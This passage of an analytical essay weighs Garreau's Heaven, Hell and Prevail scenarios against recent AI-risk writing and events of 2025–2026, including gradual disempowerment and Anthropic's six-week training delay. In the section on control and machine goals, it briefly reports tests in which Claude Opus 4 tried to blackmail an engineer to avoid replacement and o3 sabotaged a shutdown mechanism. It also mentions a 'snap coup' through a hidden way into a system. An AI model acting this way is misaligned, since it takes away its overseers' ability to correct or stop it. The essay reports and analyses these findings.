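The survivorship objection undermines the inference from humanity's continued existence, but it has less force against the nuclear record. A single bomb, or even a limited nuclear war, would have left plenty of people alive to write about it, so the absence of any attack is evidence. The appeal to millennia is also weak because people had no invention that could plausibly kill everyone before the middle of the twentieth century. The older record is about famines, plagues and wars, which many societies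 did not survive.

### Mistakes nobody can learn from

Nick Bostrom had raised a more basic objection to muddling through in "Existential Risks" (2002), three years before he reviewed Garreau's book. He argued that people learned to manage danger through long experience of things like poisonous foods, epidemics, industrial accidents and world wars, which were often terrible but left most of humanity alive to learn from them. Trial and error therefore cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the first catastrophe. People would have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

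For example, the introduction to *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) recounts how the physicist Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe calculated that this was incredibly unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in detail. The night before the first atomic test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on it. The physicists had to settle this question by calculation, because a test that ignited the air could have left no one alive to learn the result. They were much less sure how powerful the bomb would be, and their bets ranged from zero to 45 kilotons. The actual yield was about 22 kilotons.

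The best reply on Garreau's behalf is that many dangers first appear in smaller, recoverable forms that serve as warnings. The influenza of 1918 killed some 50 million people, and humanity recovered. The passengers on Flight 93 also learned from three earlier disasters. A society that muddles through well would study every small failure and fix its cause before a larger one occurred. This reply seems right for pathogens and for many faults in AI systems.

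But this reply holds only if the warning comes early enough for society to respond. If a danger doubles every year, a failure at one-eighth of the fatal scale comes only three years before the catastrophe, so a society that takes four years to agree on a response will be a year late. The small failures must also resemble the large one. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop behaving well would reassure people without giving them any useful warning.

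Garreau also considers acting before events force a response. He asks whether his readers could become "the DARPA of the second curve", doing for society what the military research agency does for technology. He also asks whether people are morally obliged to use enhancement technology to become more compassionate and wise, and whether that is their only chance of survival. This would be a kind of prevention, but people would have to wait for the first curve to supply the tools for the second.

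### Bess's two paths to 2100

Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, rates muddling much lower. He is concerned with fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI, which he thinks share a potential for uncontrolled exponential growth. On what he sees as the smart path to 2100, nations gradually build a framework of global cooperation around a stronger United Nations. He calls the alternative a "more muddled and precarious pathway". *The Other Path to 2100* (Bess, 2022) describes it as continued rivalry and arms races among the great powers, with "distressingly weak" instruments for managing the four dangers.

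Garreau thinks people prevail by muddling through, whereas Bess thinks muddling through is what they are left with if they fail to cooperate. Bess trusts the kind of institution that Garreau expects to be too slow. He does have something like a second curve, because he thinks small, purposeful changes accumulate "like compound interest", but his examples suggest that they accumulate slowly. Western Europe took four decades to get from the aftermath of the Second World War to the Maastricht Treaty, and he thinks people may take many aspects of a revitalised United Nations for granted by 2150. If AI becomes dangerous within decades, his plan has the same problem with speed as Garreau's.

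Bess allows for this to some extent. He accepts that nations may never take the smart path, and says they can follow even the muddled one in "relatively smart or stupid ways", with interim precautions that give them more time. He is also stricter than Garreau about small risks. He compares them to a shady business deal that pays a million dollars if it succeeds and gets you and your family killed if it fails. By that standard, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would be intolerable, and 70 years without a catastrophe cannot rule out a risk of that size.

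Bess knew of Garreau's *Radical Evolution*, which he lists in his website's *Alphabetical Bibliography*, a list that seems to belong to his earlier work on human enhancement. But the published *Bibliography* (Bess, 2022) of *Planet in Peril* does not include Garreau. Bess could have taken the contrast between planning and muddling from many other sources, so his two paths resemble Garreau's scenarios but don't establish that Garreau influenced him.

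## The scenarios tested against AI-risk work and events of 2025 and 2026

### Citations in recent work

Three recent papers on AI address much the same questions as *Radical Evolution*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential stories about AI and finds determinism in all three. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises some AI forecasts for treating people as onlookers, which was Garreau's complaint about Heaven and Hell. None of these papers mentions Garreau in its text, notes or references.

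Three papers are a small sample, but they are the kind of work most likely to cite Garreau. Their authors may not have needed him because they could directly cite the people he wrote about. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Kurzweil, Bostrom and Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the Singularity. In the introduction to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also cite Bostrom but not Garreau.

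The closest recent echo of Garreau's vocabulary comes from a podcast. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) introduces Gilman's September conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who refuses to believe in either heaven or hell. Kelly thinks it is silly to expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone. He calls himself a "protopian", meaning he expects slow, uneven improvement that creates new problems at every step. Gilman names the political philosopher Eric Voegelin and a 2012 science fiction novel when he explains where the heaven-or-hell pattern comes from. Heaven and hell are such old images that their use here isn't evidence of Garreau's influence.

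Kelly would not belong in the Prevail Scenario. Gilman calls him an "unapologetic techno-determinist", so although Kelly expects a middling outcome, he thinks technology will bring it about. Kelly also objects to the Curve, saying that the Singularity will always seem about to happen because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before liftoff. He is right about exponential curves, which have the same shape everywhere once rescaled, so the Curve alone cannot show when everyday life will stop making sense.

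### Control, machine goals and present harms

Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, and at the AI company Conjecture. Their "extinction doctrine" holds that people will lose control of superintelligent AI and then die out or lose all power, which is close to Garreau's Hell. Their "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the system of states. People who expect cures for most diseases and people who expect mass unemployment can both hold this view.

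Garreau has no equivalent of their "dominance doctrine", according to which the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI gains power over all the others. In this argument, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's progress speeds up and its rivals fall further behind. The leader then uses AI to develop weapons and defences that can disable a rival's forces, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent, with little loss to itself.

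This requires more than exponential growth. Suppose two countries' AI systems both double in ability every year, and one country is six months behind. The leader's systems will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. That ratio grows only if better AI also shortens the doubling time.

Joy feared that dangerous technology would reach too many people, whereas the dominance doctrine is about the danger of a few controlling it. Reducing one danger can make the other worse. Confining powerful AI to a single guarded laboratory would help against Joy's lone terrorist, but it would give whoever ran the laboratory enormous power. Amadori and colleagues mention the possibility of a "snap coup", in which an engineer with a hidden way into the system seizes control of the state.

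Garreau's scenarios also have no separate place for AI systems that pursue goals of their own. He asks whether people steer technology, which leaves out the possibility that AI systems also influence its course. In chapter 6, he treats the belief that computers will become autonomous and succeed humanity as part of the Heaven Scenario. For the extinction camp, autonomous AI is the main route to catastrophe, because a system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist being switched off. Amadori and colleagues cite early signs of such resistance in tests. The AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism.

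Oldenburg and Papyshev also consider people whom AI already harms. They analyse one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with harms such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. MIRI's view corresponds fairly well to Hell and Andreessen's to Heaven. DAIR's concerns fit none of Garreau's scenarios, all of which are about the future.

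The finding that all three groups are determinists is less convincing. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR says people may refuse to build a harmful system. Someone who says a disaster will happen unless people act does not believe it is predetermined. Garreau made a similar mistake about Joy. DAIR's defence of refusal comes close to Garreau's test for Prevail, since refusing to build something is a practical way to stop it.

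Other researchers describe each risk along several dimensions instead of sorting people into camps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) records, among other things, whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI system or many are involved, and whether the harm follows directly from a single event. This makes it easier to separate the worries that Bostrom found jumbled together in Hell.

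### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. Workers' pay equals about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. A government that depends on taxing workers has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

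If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human decision-makers will lose out to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

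This scenario is hard to place in Garreau's scheme. The economy booms along the way, as in Heaven, but the process could end in extinction, as in Hell. People also make choices throughout, as when a manager picks the cheaper software or a lonely person picks an AI companion. Garreau contrasts futures that technology determines with futures that people choose, but here people's choices lead to an outcome that none of them controls.

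Prevail also depends on ordinary people having some leverage, as strikers do when their employer needs their work. In chapter 6, Lanier imagines bots replacing the immigrants who run convenience stores and dry cleaners, and he asks whether a bot would know a customer well enough to give her garden seeds along with her shirts. Kulveit and colleagues would ask what bargaining power the shopkeepers still have once bots can replace them.

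### Two relatives of Prevail

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject both utopian and dystopian visions because both treat AI as something like a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal through ordinary economic and political processes. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into useful products, and adopting those products. Each stage takes time, and they expect adoption to lag decades behind technical ability in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend resilience and warn against drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence.

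"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the most developed argument resembling Prevail in the recent literature, and it adds a mechanism that Garreau's version lacked. Garreau had a hunch that people would change the course of the Curve. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why society might change much more slowly than technical ability rises, since organisations have to reorganise, regulators have to approve, and users have to learn. But Lanier expected radical change, whereas they expect something more familiar. Slow adoption is also only partly a matter of choice. A hospital may take twenty years to adopt a system because it has decided to be careful, or because its computers are old.

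The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects arriving gradually would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection seems right, and gradual disempowerment makes it more serious. If people can lose their influence through thousands of ordinary business decisions, slow adoption gives them more time to respond but does not make the outcome safe.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, answers Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks they describe society sliding towards disaster with little resistance, whereas people have usually resisted when technology threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He mentions hunger strikes against AI companies and the Hollywood writers who won rules on AI in 2023. He also expects people whose income depends on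 AI to form an opposing bloc.

His main idea is a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Predicting superintelligence could have the opposite effect, because if enough people believed it was coming, they might stop it.

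This closely resembles Prevail but is less cheerful than Garreau's version. Garreau and Jedlička both use the printing press as an example. Garreau associates it with democracy and science, while Jedlička notes that it helped spread the Reformation and probably contributed to the Thirty Years' War. Jedlička makes a good case that the future will not be smooth, but he does not claim it will be good. He says a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

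He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another and weaken the resistance. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Skilled workers could change a great deal if they organise while companies still need them, but a strike may accomplish very little once AI can do their jobs.

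### The nine early warning signs

Garreau ends chapter 6 with nine early warning signs of Prevail. The verdicts below apply them mainly to AI.

| Early warning sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Resistance to the Curve has an effect worldwide | Unmet |
| 2. The world sees certain technologies as worth slowing or stopping | Unmet |
| 3. Supposedly inevitable technologies take much longer than expected | Unclear |
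| 4. Researchers voluntarily stop work they consider too dangerous | Met |
| 5. Researchers decline funding for dangerous topics | Unclear |
| 6. Researchers decline money from organisations they distrust | Unclear |
| 7. Moore's Law fails because of physical limits | Unclear |
| 8. Software fails to keep up, ending exponential growth in computing power | Unmet |
| 9. Society's development has little correlation with exponential technology | Unclear |

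The result for the third sign differs by technology. The law students with total recall in Garreau's prologue were expected around 2020 but did not appear. AI has advanced much faster.

The seventh is unclear because people keep changing what Moore's Law means. Glenn Lockwood, in a note on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the essay's claim of a "smooth, unyielding" rise in AI's abilities to the way people reinterpreted Moore's Law so that it would still hold (*From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). If engineers can redefine what is doubling, physical limits on one kind of chip will not show whether the law has ended.

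The ninth sign of Prevail is a weak correlation between the development of technology and that of society. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right, technology is advancing quickly while government barely moves, which fits the sign. But Amodei considers this gap a danger, as Garreau did by 2015. Nobody has a good measure of how society as a whole is developing, so the verdict remains unclear.

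### Lanier's argument about software

The eighth sign comes from Lanier, who told Garreau that the most important fact about the future of technology was that software does not follow Moore's Law. Programmers build on old code, and bugs get worse as programs grow very large. Lanier therefore expected super-smart nanorobots to run "for nanoseconds between crashes". He joked that this would at least give everyone on earth a job on a help desk.

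Vinge replied that people would soon grow software instead of writing it line by line. He added that if people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", it would be a bad sign for anyone expecting the Singularity soon. Kurzweil replied that his company's speech-recognition software had cost $5,000 with a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985 and $50 with a 100,000-word vocabulary by the turn of the century. He estimated that the value of software doubled every six years.

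Kurzweil's example does not fit his estimate. The price per word fell from $5 to a twentieth of a cent in about fifteen years, a 10,000-fold improvement, or a doubling roughly every fourteen months. He had picked an unusually favorable case. Vinge's test also counted against the optimists, because programmers were still writing code by hand in 2015.

Lanier's prediction has nevertheless failed. Amodei reports that AI could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the big AI companies. Developers train these models on data, much as Vinge expected, so their abilities do not depend on someone writing an enormous program without mistakes.

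Part of Lanier's complaint still holds. The amount of code that AI writes doesn't show how buggy that code is, and in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a "big gap between models and products". Unreliable software could still delay the use of AI in hospitals or air traffic control. But that would slow adoption, whereas Lanier predicted that bad software would hold back the technology itself.

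### Resignations, protests and a six-week delay

Only the fourth sign is clearly met. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Gilman calls this one of many similar resignations. But the sign proves little, since Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed even though he publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks explained that competition keeps people building. The fifth and sixth signs are harder to judge because researchers who turn down grants or employers seldom announce it.

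The first and second signs require worldwide effects or agreement. Jedlička concedes that protests are not yet large enough to halt the spread of AI. No treaty limits the training of advanced models, and even people who want to slow AI down disagree about whether to stop it.

The best candidate for prevailing in Garreau's sense is a decision that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the announcement came in a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei says the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage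 reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

The philosophy of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is very close to Prevail. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He believes AI's abilities rise smoothly but denies that this settles the outcome. Lanier took the same position on the Curve. But Garreau put his faith in ordinary people, whereas this decision came from the head of one of the leading companies.

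The delay was more than mere rhetoric, which Garreau's rule excludes. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may still have little effect on the Curve, because it applies to one model at one company and competitors can keep training. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

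The rule also excludes moving the Curve from one place to another, and a delay at one company may simply give its rivals the lead. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both take this problem seriously but draw different conclusions. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among Amodei's proposals. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

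The delay may still be more valuable than its length suggests. An action can pass Garreau's test by speeding up good changes as well as by slowing bad ones, and Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve security and alignment. If the six weeks lead to a model that is harder to steal and more reliably does what people want, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive hardly any later. The model does not exist yet, and nobody outside the company can yet check whether the delay will have this effect.
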